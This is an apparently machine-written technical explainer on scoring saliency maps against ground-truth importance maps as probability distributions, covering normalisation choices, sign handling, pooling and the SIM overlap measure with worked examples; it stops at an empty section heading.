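# Comparing saliency maps with ground-truth importance maps as probability distributions

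## Attribution maps, ground-truth maps and why both are treated as distributions

An attribution map, or saliency map, assigns each pixel of an image a number that measures how much that pixel contributed to a model's output. If a neural network labels a photograph "heron", the map for that label should have high values on the pixels that led to the label and low values on the rest. Researchers usually display the map as a heatmap. Many procedures, called explanation methods, produce such maps. Two methods often produce visibly different maps for the same network and photograph, so users need a way to tell which to trust.

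One way to evaluate an explanation method is to score its attribution map against a ground-truth map, which shows the pixels that mattered. A common approach is to rescale both maps so that each sums to one, treat them as probability distributions over the pixels, and measure how far apart they are. There are several measures for this, and the choice of measure can change which explanation method scores best.

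The main alternative, which needs no reference map, is to delete the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the model's output falls. In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) object that deletion produces images unlike the training images. The output may then fall because the image is unusual, even if the deleted pixels were unimportant.

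The term "saliency map" can mislead because vision scientists also use it for a prediction of where people will look in an image. The measures for comparing maps come from their field, and papers on explanation often use the term in both senses.

### How explanation methods produce maps

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola et al., 2026) defines an attribution map as a signed score for every pixel in an image, computed for one class, normally the class the model predicted. Positive scores are evidence for the class and negative scores evidence against it. Most attribution methods belong to one of three families.

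Backpropagation methods work backwards through the network from the class score to the pixels. The simplest takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides the score among the neurons of one layer after another, so that the pixel values add up, at least approximately, to the score. Class activation mapping (CAM) methods take a weighted sum of a convolutional layer's feature maps, which are coarse grids of activations, and enlarge the result to the size of the image. Grad-CAM, a widely used CAM method, gets its weights by averaging gradients and sets negative values in the sum to zero. Occlusion methods cover parts of the image and record how the score changes. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the results of many such occlusions. Some methods are hybrids, such as Score-CAM, which weights feature maps by a kind of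 occlusion.

### What a ground-truth map is true of

Nobody knows which pixels a network used for an ordinary photograph. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises baseball bats. Bats tend to appear with hitters and gloves, so a network can do well by detecting those instead. A correct attribution map would then highlight the hitter and the glove but not the bat, even though a person would expect the bat to matter. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes ground truth in real-world datasets as "fundamentally ill-defined" for this reason. Researchers have found three substitutes for ground truth.

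The first is to plant the importance. In *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023), Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover generate images that contain simple patterns such as circles, squares and crosses, and compute each image's label from a formula of their own choosing,

$$F(I)=\sum_i w_i\, g(p_i, I),$$

where $g(p_i, I)$ is some fact about pattern $p_i$ in image $I$, such as how often it occurs, and $w_i$ is its weight. With weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18, the first pattern matters about twice as much as the second. They then train a network to reproduce the labels. The weights, laid over the pixels of the patterns, become the ground-truth map; the AIXI datasets come from this procedure.

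Such a map is correct for the labelling formula, but it is correct for the network only if the network learned that formula. High accuracy is good but incomplete evidence that it did. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested this by comparing their ground truth with maps from a version of LIME modified so that it could test every combination of occluded patterns, and the two were close. The test is a little circular, because such datasets are meant to evaluate methods like LIME. However, they also ran it with the formula in place of the network, which removes one source of doubt.

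Kim and colleagues check the network more directly. Their images are black, 64 by 64 pixels, with a letter and two boxes that may or may not be present. They sort the possible combinations into up to twelve groups, label each group according to the reasoning they want the network to learn, and test the trained network on new images from every group. Some groups differ in only one feature, so the test shows whether that feature alone changes the prediction. *ShapBPT* (2026) goes further in one experiment by replacing the network with an "ideal model", a formula whose output is the fraction of the object's pixels still visible. The object's outline is therefore the correct explanation by construction. CAM methods cannot be included in this comparison because they need a convolutional layer, which the formula lacks.

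Object masks are easier to obtain, because many image collections already come with outlines or boxes that people drew around the objects. A researcher can count everything inside the outline as important. However, the mask records only where the object is, and the classifier may use other parts of the image. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), who use boxes around everyday objects and masks of brain tumours in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, acknowledge that even a faithful explanation will score lower if the classifier draws on the surroundings. The opposite mismatch also occurs, since a network may need only part of the object, such as a beak. A low score against a mask can therefore mean that the explanation is bad or that the network relies on unexpected parts of the image, which is a problem because one of the main reasons to make attribution maps is to detect such networks.

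The third substitute is human gaze. An eye tracker records the points where people's eyes rest, known as fixations, and researchers blur those points into a smooth map. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) uses a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle, about 35 pixels there, which roughly matches the part of the image that an eye has in focus and also allows for tracker error. A gaze map depends on who looked and what task they had. In the three datasets that Stefani and colleagues use, twenty-five people with no training in ornithology had three seconds to tell similar bird species apart, one radiologist read 1,083 chest X-rays, and twenty observers looked freely at faces. The networks never saw the gaze data in training, so they were not taught to agree with it. Even so, a network can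 classify birds correctly from feathers that novices would not look at. *There is More to Attention* (2025) treats agreement with gaze as a measure of "plausibility" rather than "correctness", which seems right.

### Why raw maps do not compare

Even with a settled reference map, subtracting the saliency map from it pixel by pixel would give a meaningless result, because the two maps differ in scale, sign and resolution.

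Attribution maps and ground-truth maps have unrelated scales. A gradient is a change in class score per unit of pixel brightness. The values of an LRP map add up to the class score, so they grow with it. Stefani and colleagues receive their gaze maps as greyscale images with values from 0 to 255. Multiplying an attribution map by a thousand would preserve its proportions but change its pixel-by-pixel differences from the ground-truth map.

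Some attribution methods return negative values, which is a problem because most reference maps, such as counts of how often people look at each pixel, have none. The maps also differ in resolution. The Grad-CAM maps of Stefani and colleagues start as grids of 14 by 14 cells for images of 448 by 448 pixels, so each value covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, while a gradient map has a value for every pixel.

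The remedy is normalisation: bring both maps to the same grid, deal with the negative values, and divide each map by its total. The attribution map becomes a set of non-negative numbers $P(u)$, one for each pixel $u$, and the ground-truth map becomes $Q(u)$, with

$$\sum_u P(u)=\sum_u Q(u)=1.$$

When a map is treated as a distribution, each pixel's value is its mass, meaning its share of the map's total. Shares have no units, so a gradient map can be compared with a gaze map using measures from information theory, statistics and optimal transport.

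The fixed total has a further effect. Wherever $P$ exceeds $Q$, it must fall short of $Q$ somewhere else by the same amount overall:

$$\sum_u \max(P(u)-Q(u),\,0)=\sum_u \max(Q(u)-P(u),\,0).$$

Normalizing each map to sum to one prevents a method from doing well by making everything bright, because any mass it places on the background reduces the share left for the important pixels. Normalization also removes the map's overall strength, so a faint map, from an image where the method assigned almost no importance to any pixel, looks as strong as any other.

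A saliency map can still put mass on unimportant pixels, which is a false positive, or too little mass on an important pixel, which is a false negative. A false negative can occur without a false positive, because a map can put all its mass on one important pixel and leave none for another. How much each error should count is disputed. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), which uses images with planted shapes, counts an explanation as correct if it highlights any subset of the important pixels and nothing outside them, so it doesn't penalize incomplete maps. A missing region is harder to excuse when the ground truth is a gaze map.

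### From gaze prediction to explanation

Researchers who predict eye movements faced the same problem earlier. In *A Benchmark of Computational Models of Saliency to Predict Human Fixations*, Judd, Durand and Torralba (2012) recorded 39 people looking at 300 photographs and used three measures to score how well ten models predicted the fixations. One measure treats the map as a detector of fixated pixels and takes the area under its ROC curve, which plots hits against false alarms. The other two compare whole maps. Similarity (SIM) adds up the mass that two maps share, and earth mover's distance (EMD) also accounts for how far apart the masses lie. Both came from work on matching and retrieving images.

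Riche, Duvinage and colleagues (2013) named the approach in *Saliency and Human Fixations*, where they sorted twelve measures into value-based, location-based and distribution-based groups and ranked twelve models on 235 images with each measure. For SIM and for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, they divided each map by its sum. The five distribution-based measures had a concordance of 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings, so the ranking of models still depended on which of them was used. They agreed with one another less than the measures in either of the other groups did.

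Research on explanations later adopted this idea. In both of their 2023 papers, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite Riche and colleagues as grounds for treating attribution maps as probability distributions, and in the paper on generating datasets they conclude that one "must" do so. The earlier work doesn't support that requirement, because Riche and colleagues recommended a set of three measures, one of which is a version of the ROC area and doesn't need distributions. The practice has still spread to later work such as *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), which adopts SIM and Kullback–Leibler divergence and identifies gaze research as the field that has studied the comparison of such maps most extensively.

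The move changed what the numbers mean. In gaze research, they are probabilities in the plain sense. Each fixation is like a draw from an underlying distribution, so if a pixel has a mass of 0.3, about three fixations in ten should land on it. The blurred map estimates that distribution, and the estimate improves with more draws. *Supplemental Material for A Benchmark of Computational Models of Saliency*, by Judd, Durand and Torralba, plots the similarity between fixation maps from two separate groups of observers, which climbs towards 1 as the groups grow.

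A mass of 0.3 on a pixel means that the pixel holds 30% of the attribution map's total. It does not describe a random draw of pixels or a 30% chance that the pixel is important. Such chances need not sum to one, since ten pixels can all be important for certain. Mass is also a share of the total in a ground-truth map made from an object mask, where each object pixel's mass depends only on how many pixels the object covers.

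Even gaze research distinguishes saliency maps from probability densities. Kümmerer (2018) argued that a gaze model should be a probability density over possible fixations, and that a saliency map should be derived from it to suit a particular measure. The *MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark*, now run by Kümmerer, Bylinskii and colleagues, accepts both kinds of entry. The difference matters most at zero. Bylinskii and colleagues point out that a zero in a true density means a fixation there is impossible, while in a plain map it may only mean that one is less likely. For explanations, it is safer to treat the values in a unit-sum map as shares of a fixed total. SIM and EMD require only this. Kullback–Leibler divergence can also be computed on such a map, but its usual interpretation depends on the values being real probabilities.

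### Four maps of ten pixels

An image with a single row of ten pixels is enough to show how the measures differ. Only pixels 4 and 5 matter, and they matter equally, so the ground-truth map has a mass of 0.5 on each. Four explanation methods have each produced a map, already scaled to sum to one.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
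| Sharp map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat map | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shifted map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy map | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The sharp map has no false positives, but it misses pixel 5. The flat map doesn't show where the important pixels are, but it gives each of them some mass. The shifted map has exactly the right shape but is off by two pixels, which leaves every important pixel empty. Few people would notice this error on a heatmap of a large photograph. The noisy map has its two peaks in the correct positions and a little mass on every other pixel, similar to the speckle that gradient methods tend to leave.

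Which of the four is the best explanation, and which is the worst? It is worth settling on an order before seeing any scores.

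## Turning a map into a distribution

The decisions made before dividing a map by its total are harder than the division itself, and each discards some information. Two researchers who start from the same raw map can therefore get different distributions and different scores.

Stefani and colleagues write out their whole procedure, which makes it a good case to follow. They start from a map $S$ with one score per location and apply four steps:

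$$\hat S=\mathcal R(S),\qquad S^+(u)=\max(\hat S(u),0),\qquad \bar S(u)=\frac{S^+(u)-\min S^+}{\max S^+-\min S^+},\qquad P(u)=\frac{\bar S(u)}{\sum_v \bar S(v)}.$$

Each saliency map is resampled to the size of the image ($\mathcal R$), its negative scores are set to zero, the result is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (min–max scaling), and each value is divided by the sum. The human gaze maps go through the same four steps. If a map has a separate score for each colour, these scores are merged before the first step.

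### Getting both maps onto one grid

Bilinear resampling gives each new pixel a weighted average of the nearest old ones. Enlarging a coarse map this way spreads each cell's score over a larger area and blurs the edges, but adds no detail. Stefani and colleagues also test a Vision Transformer, a network that reads an image as a sequence of square patches. Its maps have 28 by 28 cells, so they can hold four times as many independent values as the 14 by 14 Grad-CAM maps. The number of cells limits how much detail a map can show, however faithful the method is.

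The row of ten pixels shows how a coarse grid affects the comparison. Suppose a method works with five cells, each two pixels wide. The important pixels, 4 and 5, lie in different cells, so the method's best possible map highlights both cells, which cover pixels 3 to 6. Copied onto ten pixels, this map has a mass of 0.25 on each of those four, and half of its mass lies outside the target. Shrinking the ground truth to five cells instead would make the two maps identical. It would also increase the shifted map's overlap with the ground truth, from none of its mass on ten pixels to half on five cells.

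Ground-truth masks need resampling too. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, test ten explanation methods on a network that answers questions about rendered scenes of simple solid shapes. For the question "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the ground truth is the sphere's pixels. The scenes measure 320 by 480 pixels, but the network takes images of 128 by 128, so the masks must be resized to match. Arras and colleagues resize each mask exactly as they resize the image, then count every pixel with a value above zero as part of the object, because resizing also blurs the object's border in the network's input. A pixel that is only one-twentieth sphere therefore counts in full, which makes the target slightly larger than the object.

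### One score per pixel

A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and gradient methods and LRP return a score for each number. Merging a pixel's three scores into one is called pooling. Pooling loses the information about which colour mattered, and it can change which pixel looks more important.

If one pixel has channel scores of 2, −2 and 0, and another has scores of 1, 1 and 1, adding the channels gives 0 for the first pixel and 3 for the second. Adding the absolute values gives 4 and 3, which reverses the order. Taking the largest absolute value gives 2 and 1, and adding the squares gives 8 and 3.

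Arras and colleagues found no consensus in the literature on how to pool, so they tried six basic methods and repeated four of them with negative scores first set to zero, for ten in total. Grad-CAM needs no pooling because its map has a single non-negative value at each location.

### Negative scores

Even after pooling, a map can contain negative scores, which a probability distribution can't have. Three common fixes are to set negative scores to zero (the positive part), to drop the minus signs (the absolute value), or to subtract the lowest score from every pixel's score so that the lowest becomes zero (a shift).

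Suppose a method gives pixels 4 and 5 of the row a score of 3 each, pixel 8 a score of −2 and every other pixel a score of 0. After division by the sum, the three remedies give three different distributions:

| Remedy | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 8 | Each other pixel | Total on pixels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive part | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Absolute value | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
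| Shift | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.42 |

The map matches the ground truth exactly if we keep only the positive part, but a quarter of its mass is a false positive if we take the absolute value. The shift is the worst of the three because it gives mass to seven pixels the method scored as irrelevant and none to pixel 8, which the method scored as relevant. Min–max scaling a signed map directly has the same effect as a shift. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by removing the negative scores first.

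The choice between the positive part and the absolute value depends on what the sign means. In a gradient map, a negative score means brightening the pixel would lower the class score. A dark beak against a bright sky can produce many negative scores that are as relevant as the positive ones, so the absolute value suits gradients better. In an LRP map, a negative score marks evidence against the class, so the positive part is the better match if the ground truth contains only evidence for the class.

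Stefani and colleagues keep only the positive part of each saliency map. A gaze map has no negative values, so they see no meaningful way to compare it with evidence against the class. They describe this choice as a deliberate restriction of what they test. They apply the rule to all their methods, but it changes only the maps from MambaLRP, a version of LRP for the Mamba architecture. MambaLRP's scores run from −1 to 1, while the other methods return no negative scores.

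A map can lack negative values because the method removed the negative evidence. Grad-CAM does this, and so do some versions of LRP, which pass relevance back only through positive contributions. Evidence can also cancel within a pixel. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts these backward calculations as a two-player game, proves that in ReLU networks the gradient at each input is the difference between two non-negative quantities, one for each player. If those quantities are 5 and 4 at one pixel and 1 and 0 at another, both pixels get a score of 1, and taking the positive part or the absolute value leaves those scores equal.

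The order of resampling and removing negative scores also matters. If a cell with a score of 1 lies beside a cell with a score of −1, bilinear resampling puts values near zero between them. Setting the negative score to zero first would make those values close to 0.5. Stefani and colleagues resample first, so they lose some positive evidence next to negative evidence, as well as the negative evidence itself.

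### Min–max scaling and the background

Min–max scaling looks harmless, since it only moves the values into the range from 0 to 1. It has two parts, however: it subtracts the smallest value and then divides by the range. The later division by the sum cancels the second part. If $m$ is the smallest value of the non-negative map $S^+$ and $n$ is the number of pixels, the final distribution is

$$P(u)=\frac{S^+(u)-m}{\sum_v S^+(v)-n\,m}.$$

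The range has dropped out, but $m$ has not. The scaling therefore removes a uniform background from the map.

The noisy map already sums to one, so dividing by the sum leaves it unchanged, with 40% of the mass outside the target. Min–max scaling first subtracts 0.05 from every pixel, which reduces the eight background pixels to zero and the two important ones from 0.3 to 0.25. Dividing by the new sum, 0.5, then raises each important pixel to 0.5. The result is identical to the ground truth, so the noisy map will get a perfect score on every measure.

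This happens because the noisy map is an equal mixture of the flat map and the ground truth, and min–max scaling removes the flat half. When the flat map itself is scaled, subtracting 0.1 from every pixel leaves only zeros, and the range is also zero, so the result is zero divided by zero. Stefani and colleagues define 0/0 as 0 so that their measures always have a value. Extending this convention to the scaling steps would not help, because the resulting map would sum to zero instead of one. Dividing the flat map by its sum, without min–max scaling, avoids the problem.

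The sharp and shifted maps already contain zeros, so min–max scaling leaves them as they are. The same is true of any map with at least one pixel at zero. This makes the step fragile, because changing one unimportant pixel can take a map from perfect to mediocre. If pixel 10 of the noisy map were 0 instead of 0.05, scaling would subtract nothing, and about 37% of the mass would remain outside the target.

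Min–max scaling probably affects some explanation methods more than others. Grad-CAM maps often contain zeros. Score-CAM gives every feature map a positive weight, so if the feature maps are themselves non-negative, its map can easily be above zero everywhere. Scaling would then subtract a background from the Score-CAM map but not from the Grad-CAM map of the same image.

Subtracting the background can be reasonable, because a constant carries no information about location and heatmaps usually hide it by running their colours from the lowest value to the highest. But if a method divides the class score among the pixels, as LRP does, a background value means that the pixel contributed to the score. In the noisy map this is false for eight pixels out of ten, and an evaluation should count that error. For such methods, dividing by the sum without min–max scaling seems safer.

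Maps that contain only zeros need a rule under any scaling. Arras and colleagues found that Grad-CAM sometimes returned such maps and excluded them from their analysis. This is reasonable for judging the nonzero maps a method produces, but it can make a method that often returns all-zero maps look better than it is. Replacing each all-zero map with a uniform one would still count these failures in the average.

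### Softmax and blur

Softmax is another way to get a distribution. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$P(u)=\frac{e^{S(u)/T}}{\sum_v e^{S(v)/T}}.$$

Softmax accepts negative scores, never returns a zero, and turns a flat map into a uniform distribution. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result. Multiplying every score by a constant can change it a lot, whereas normalizing by the sum gives the same distribution regardless of scale. The temperature $T$ sets how sharp the distribution is, and there is no obvious value for it.

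With $T=1$, softmax leaves only 24% of the noisy map's mass on the two important pixels, hardly more than the 20% of the flat map. Multiplying the same scores by ten would raise this to 75%, and multiplying them by a hundred would raise it to almost 100%. This dependence on scale is a serious drawback because attribution scores have arbitrary units. The problem is worse for large images. An LRP map that divides a class score of 10 among the 200,704 pixels of a 448 by 448 image has an average score of about 0.00005. Softmax will make such a map almost flat unless a few pixels hold most of the total. Softmax suits models trained to output a distribution, because training sets the scale of their scores.

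A map blurred with a Gaussian still has to be divided by its sum. Blurring moves some of each pixel's mass to its neighbours, which fills in gaps and reduces the effect of small errors in position. Suppose each pixel keeps half of its mass and passes a quarter to each side. The sharp map then has 0.25 on pixel 3, 0.5 on pixel 4 and 0.25 on pixel 5. The important pixel it had missed now holds a quarter of the map's mass, but another quarter lies outside the target.

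The width of the blur that turns fixations into a gaze map also affects the scores. In a synthetic test, Bylinskii and colleagues found that a prediction centred on exactly the right place reached the maximum SIM only when its blur was as wide as the ground truth's, and that SIM fell more steeply than the other measures as the widths diverged. They also note that tuning the blur on a training set can raise a model's score. An explanation method that produces smooth blobs therefore has an advantage over one that produces fine speckle, even if both pick out the same region. Blurring every attribution map to match the ground truth would reduce that advantage but would also erase real detail.

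Blur can also make a published heatmap look better than the map that was scored. Arras and colleagues print two versions of each map: one shows the unblurred pooled scores, and the other is laid over the image after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2% of the image's size. They score the maps without the blur.

### How pooling and sign handling change the scores

Arras and colleagues used two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total that falls inside the target. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the target, where K is the number of pixels in the target. For each method and measure, they kept the pooling that gave the highest score.

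Summing the squared channel scores generally gave the best mass accuracy. But Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank reference image to the real one, and Deconvnet, an older method, did best when negative scores were set to zero before squaring. Taking the largest absolute value gave the best rank accuracy for every method.

Squaring does well on mass accuracy because it makes large scores larger relative to small ones. The effect can be stronger than the name of the pooling suggests. For the plain gradient method, the variant with the best mass accuracy squared the gradients first, and the pooling then squared them again, so the map being scored was a sum of fourth powers of the gradient.

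| Treatment of the noisy map, before division by the sum | Mass on the two important pixels |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Squaring | 0.90 |
| Fourth power | 0.997 |
| Min–max scaling | 1.00 |
| Blur (a quarter to each side) | 0.475 |

No treatment in the table adds information about where the important pixels are. Squaring improves the result here because the two highest scores are already in the right place, but it would make the result worse if they were in the wrong place. Squaring non-negative scores does not change their order, so it does not affect rank accuracy.

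The results of Arras and colleagues hint at how much this matters in practice. On questions about large objects, the gradient method and Grad-CAM had the same average rank accuracy, 0.55, but their mass accuracies were 0.82 and 0.29, respectively. The gradients had been raised to the fourth power, while no power had been applied to the Grad-CAM maps. Powers cannot explain the whole gap, because Grad-CAM maps are also much smoother and came from different layers of the network for the two measures. Even so, when one map has been squared and another has not, part of the difference in their mass accuracy comes from the squaring.

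The tables give only the score of the best pooling, so they do not show how much a poor choice would lower it. Arras and colleagues also chose the pooling on the benchmark itself, without holding back a separate set of images. They acknowledge that this differs from normal practice in machine learning, and that users of an explanation method have no ground truth to tune against. Their figures are best read as what each method can achieve with favourable settings. Stefani and colleagues instead use one fixed pipeline for every method, which is fairer in one sense, but they do not test whether another pipeline would change the order of the methods.

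Anyone who uses that pipeline can check whether min–max scaling changes the ranking of methods. Stefani and colleagues also report the Pearson correlation between the two maps, which stays the same if every value in a map is multiplied by a positive number or has a constant added to it. Min–max scaling and division by the sum therefore cannot affect it. SIM, Kullback–Leibler divergence and EMD can change, because division by the sum removes differences of scale but not the effect of an added constant. If two methods swap places under one of these three measures when min–max scaling is left out, while their correlations stay the same, the scaling caused the swap.

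### The ground truth needs the same decisions

Dividing a binary mask by its sum gives a uniform distribution over the object. The single targets of Arras and colleagues cover between 40 and 2,040 pixels, so the mass of each target pixel ranges from 0.025 in the smallest target to about 0.0005 in the largest.

The uniform distribution assumes that every part of the object is equally important, but a network may need only part of it. Arras and colleagues allowed for this by designing measures that require most of the map's mass to fall on the object but do not require it to cover the whole object. A measure that compares the two distributions pixel by pixel will penalise a map that concentrates on one part of the object.

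When objects are weighted, a weight can apply to each pixel or to the object as a whole. The choice matters for the weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use, because their shapes have random sizes. Suppose an image contains a circle of 100 pixels, a square of 400 and a cross of 200. One option is to give every pixel its object's weight and then divide by the total, which is 100 × 0.55 + 400 × 0.27 + 200 × 0.18 = 199. The other is to divide each object's weight evenly among its pixels, so that the pixel values add up to that weight.

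| Object | Weight | Pixels | Share of mass, weight on every pixel | Share of mass, weight shared over the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.55 | 100 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Square | 0.27 | 400 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Cross | 0.18 | 200 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

In the first version, the square holds over half of the mass, although its weight is half the circle's. An explanation method that put 55% of its mass on the circle would be correct in the second version and badly wrong in the first. The two versions agree only if all the objects are the same size.

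Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build their map from the position and weight of each object but do not say which version they use. Their labels depend on how many shapes of each kind an image contains, so a large circle counts for no more than a small one. Dividing each object's weight among its pixels therefore suits their labels, and it also suits methods whose pixel scores add up to the output. Methods such as LIME usually compute one weight for a whole region and display it on every pixel, which matches the first version. A benchmark that includes both kinds of method will favour one of them, whichever version it uses.

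The number of objects also matters, because an image can contain two shapes of the same kind. The simplest labelling formula is a weighted sum of the counts, so each of two circles adds as much to the label as a single circle would. If the image also has one square and one cross, the weights add up to 1.55, and the two circles together should hold 71% of the mass. Another formula passes each count through a sine curve that flattens towards the top, so a second circle adds less than the first, and fixed weights only approximate each circle's contribution.

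Gaze maps are easier to convert, but storing them as images can change their values. An 8-bit greyscale image has 256 levels, so the parts of a gaze map below roughly 1/255 of its peak may become exactly zero. If the lowest level in the image is above zero, min–max scaling subtracts it from the gaze map as well.

### Sign and total as part of the explanation

Some researchers would object to the whole procedure, on the grounds that the sign and total of an attribution map are part of what it explains. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey methods that divide a prediction among the inputs, and one property they examine is completeness. A complete method returns scores that add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a reference image:

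$$\sum_u S(u)=f(x)-f(x').$$

In the signed example above, the scores of 3, 3 and −2 add up to 4. If the method is complete, the image's class score is therefore 4 higher than the reference image's. Scores of 0.3, 0.3 and −0.2 would mean a difference of 0.4, and scores of 3, 3 and −6 would mean no difference, because pixel 8 cancels the other two. Keeping only the positive scores and dividing them by their sum turns all three maps into the same distribution, with 0.5 each on pixels 4 and 5.

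Turning a map into a distribution discards its original total, which evaluators do rely on. Arras and colleagues use completeness to check that they have computed Integrated Gradients accurately, and they discard any case where the total is off by 1% or more. They then square the scores, so completeness no longer holds. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use a version of EMD that penalizes unequal totals, but the penalty is always zero once both maps sum to one.

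How much the objection matters depends on the ground truth. A gaze map or an object mask has no negative values, and its total reflects how long people looked or how large the object is. Neither gives a meaningful comparison for the sign or total of an attribution map, so the argument of Stefani and colleagues holds. Their argument is weaker for planted ground truth. One of the labelling rules of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues puts an image in the positive class if the count of one shape, minus half the count of another, is at least zero, so the second shape is evidence against the class. Dropping negative scores would remove that evidence from the comparison, and taking absolute values would treat it as evidence for the class.

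For planted ground truth of this kind, a researcher can split both maps into positive and negative parts, normalise each part separately, and compare the positive parts with each other and the negative parts with each other. This keeps the direction of the evidence but loses the relative size of the two parts, which the researcher has to report as a separate number.

Sarpong and Commey argue that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, and that studies should report those assumptions. The same reasoning applies to normalisation. A study could list its steps in order and publish, for each map, the raw total and the share of the summed absolute scores that it set to zero. The three signed maps have totals of 4, 0.4 and 0 and shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, so the two figures together are enough to tell them apart.

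## Overlap: shared mass and mass inside the target

Once two maps each sum to one, the simplest comparison is to add up the mass they have in common. SIM takes the smaller of the two masses at every pixel and sums the results:

$$\mathrm{SIM}(P,Q)=\sum_u \min(P(u),Q(u)).$$

The score is 1 if the maps are identical and 0 if no pixel has mass in both. It is also called histogram intersection or MIN.

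On the row of ten pixels, only pixels 4 and 5 can contribute to the score, because the ground truth is zero everywhere else. The noisy map has 0.3 on each, so it scores 0.6. The sharp map has a mass of 1 on pixel 4, where the ground truth has only 0.5, so it scores 0.5. The flat map scores 0.2 and the shifted map scores 0. SIM therefore ranks the noisy map above the sharp one, even though the sharp map is the only one of the four with no false positives.

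### SIM as a distance

For any two numbers $a$ and $b$, the smaller one equals half of their sum minus half of their difference:

$$\min(a,b)=\tfrac12\,(a+b-|a-b|).$$

Adding this up over all pixels, and using the fact that each map sums to one, gives

$$\mathrm{SIM}(P,Q)=1-\tfrac12\sum_u |P(u)-Q(u)|.$$

SIM is one minus the total variation distance, a standard measure in probability theory equal to half the summed absolute difference between two distributions. The noisy map differs from the ground truth by 0.2 on each important pixel and by 0.05 on each of the other eight. These differences add up to 0.8, so SIM is 1 − 0.8/2 = 0.6, as before.

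Total variation distance is also the largest difference between the masses that two maps place on the same region. The difference is largest on the region made up of all pixels where $P$ exceeds $Q$. For the noisy map, these are the eight background pixels, which hold 0.4 of its mass and none of the ground truth's. A SIM of 0.6 therefore guarantees that the two maps' masses on any region differ by at most 0.4.

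Both maps have the same total, so any excess in one place is matched by a shortfall elsewhere, and SIM must penalise false positives and false negatives equally. Bylinskii and colleagues list SIM as symmetric but also say it penalises false negatives more. These statements are compatible if an error means a change to the raw map before normalisation. Deleting pixels that hold a fraction $d$ of a perfect map's mass lowers SIM to $1-d$, while adding the same amount of raw mass to unimportant pixels lowers it only to $1/(1+d)$. With $d=0.5$, the scores are 0.5 and 0.67.

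Bylinskii and colleagues tested deletion by setting randomly chosen high-value pixels in gaze maps to zero. SIM fell from 1 to 0.78 when they removed a quarter of those pixels, to 0.59 for half and to 0.45 for three quarters. They write that the penalty for such omissions can grow without limit under SIM, as it can under Kullback–Leibler divergence. That can't be right, because SIM never goes below 0.

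### What a flat map scores

Suppose the target covers $k$ of an image's $n$ pixels and the ground truth spreads its mass evenly over them. A flat map has $1/n$ on every pixel, which is never more than the ground truth's $1/k$ on the target, so

$$\mathrm{SIM}=k\times\frac1n=\frac kn.$$

A flat map's score equals the share of the image that the target covers. In the example, this is 2 out of 10, or 0.2.

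A raw SIM means little without this baseline, because the baseline varies so much. The single targets of Arras and colleagues cover between 0.2% and 12% of the image. In the 1,000 ordinary photographs used in *Does Explainability Transfer?* by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), object outlines enclose 18% of the image on average, and bounding boxes around the same objects enclose 59%. A flat map would average a SIM of 0.18 against the outlines and 0.59 against the boxes, although it contains no information about either.

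The baseline SIM for a gaze map depends on how the map spreads its mass. Bylinskii and colleagues report an average SIM of 0.33 for a flat map on their 300 images. A map made from one person's fixations scores 0.38 against everybody else's, and a blob in the centre of the image scores 0.45 because people tend to look at the middle of a photograph. An explanation method with a SIM of 0.4 on such data would score slightly above the flat map and below the centre blob.

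One remedy is to rescale the score so that a flat map gets 0 and a perfect map gets 1. If $b$ is the flat map's SIM, the rescaled score is

$$\frac{\mathrm{SIM}-b}{1-b}.$$

The noisy map then scores 0.5, the sharp map 0.375, the flat map 0 and the shifted map −0.25. The noisy map's score equals the proportion of ground truth in it, since that map is an equal mixture of the ground truth and the flat map.

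Rescaling cannot change the order of maps for a single image, but it can change how methods compare when their scores are averaged over images. Suppose the target covers 10% of one image and 60% of another, so a flat map has SIM scores of 0.1 and 0.6. Method A scores 0.5 and 0.7, and method B scores 0.3 and 0.9, so both average 0.6. After rescaling, A averages 0.35 and B averages 0.49, because A's 0.7 on the second image is only slightly better than the flat map's 0.6.

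### Why blur matters so much

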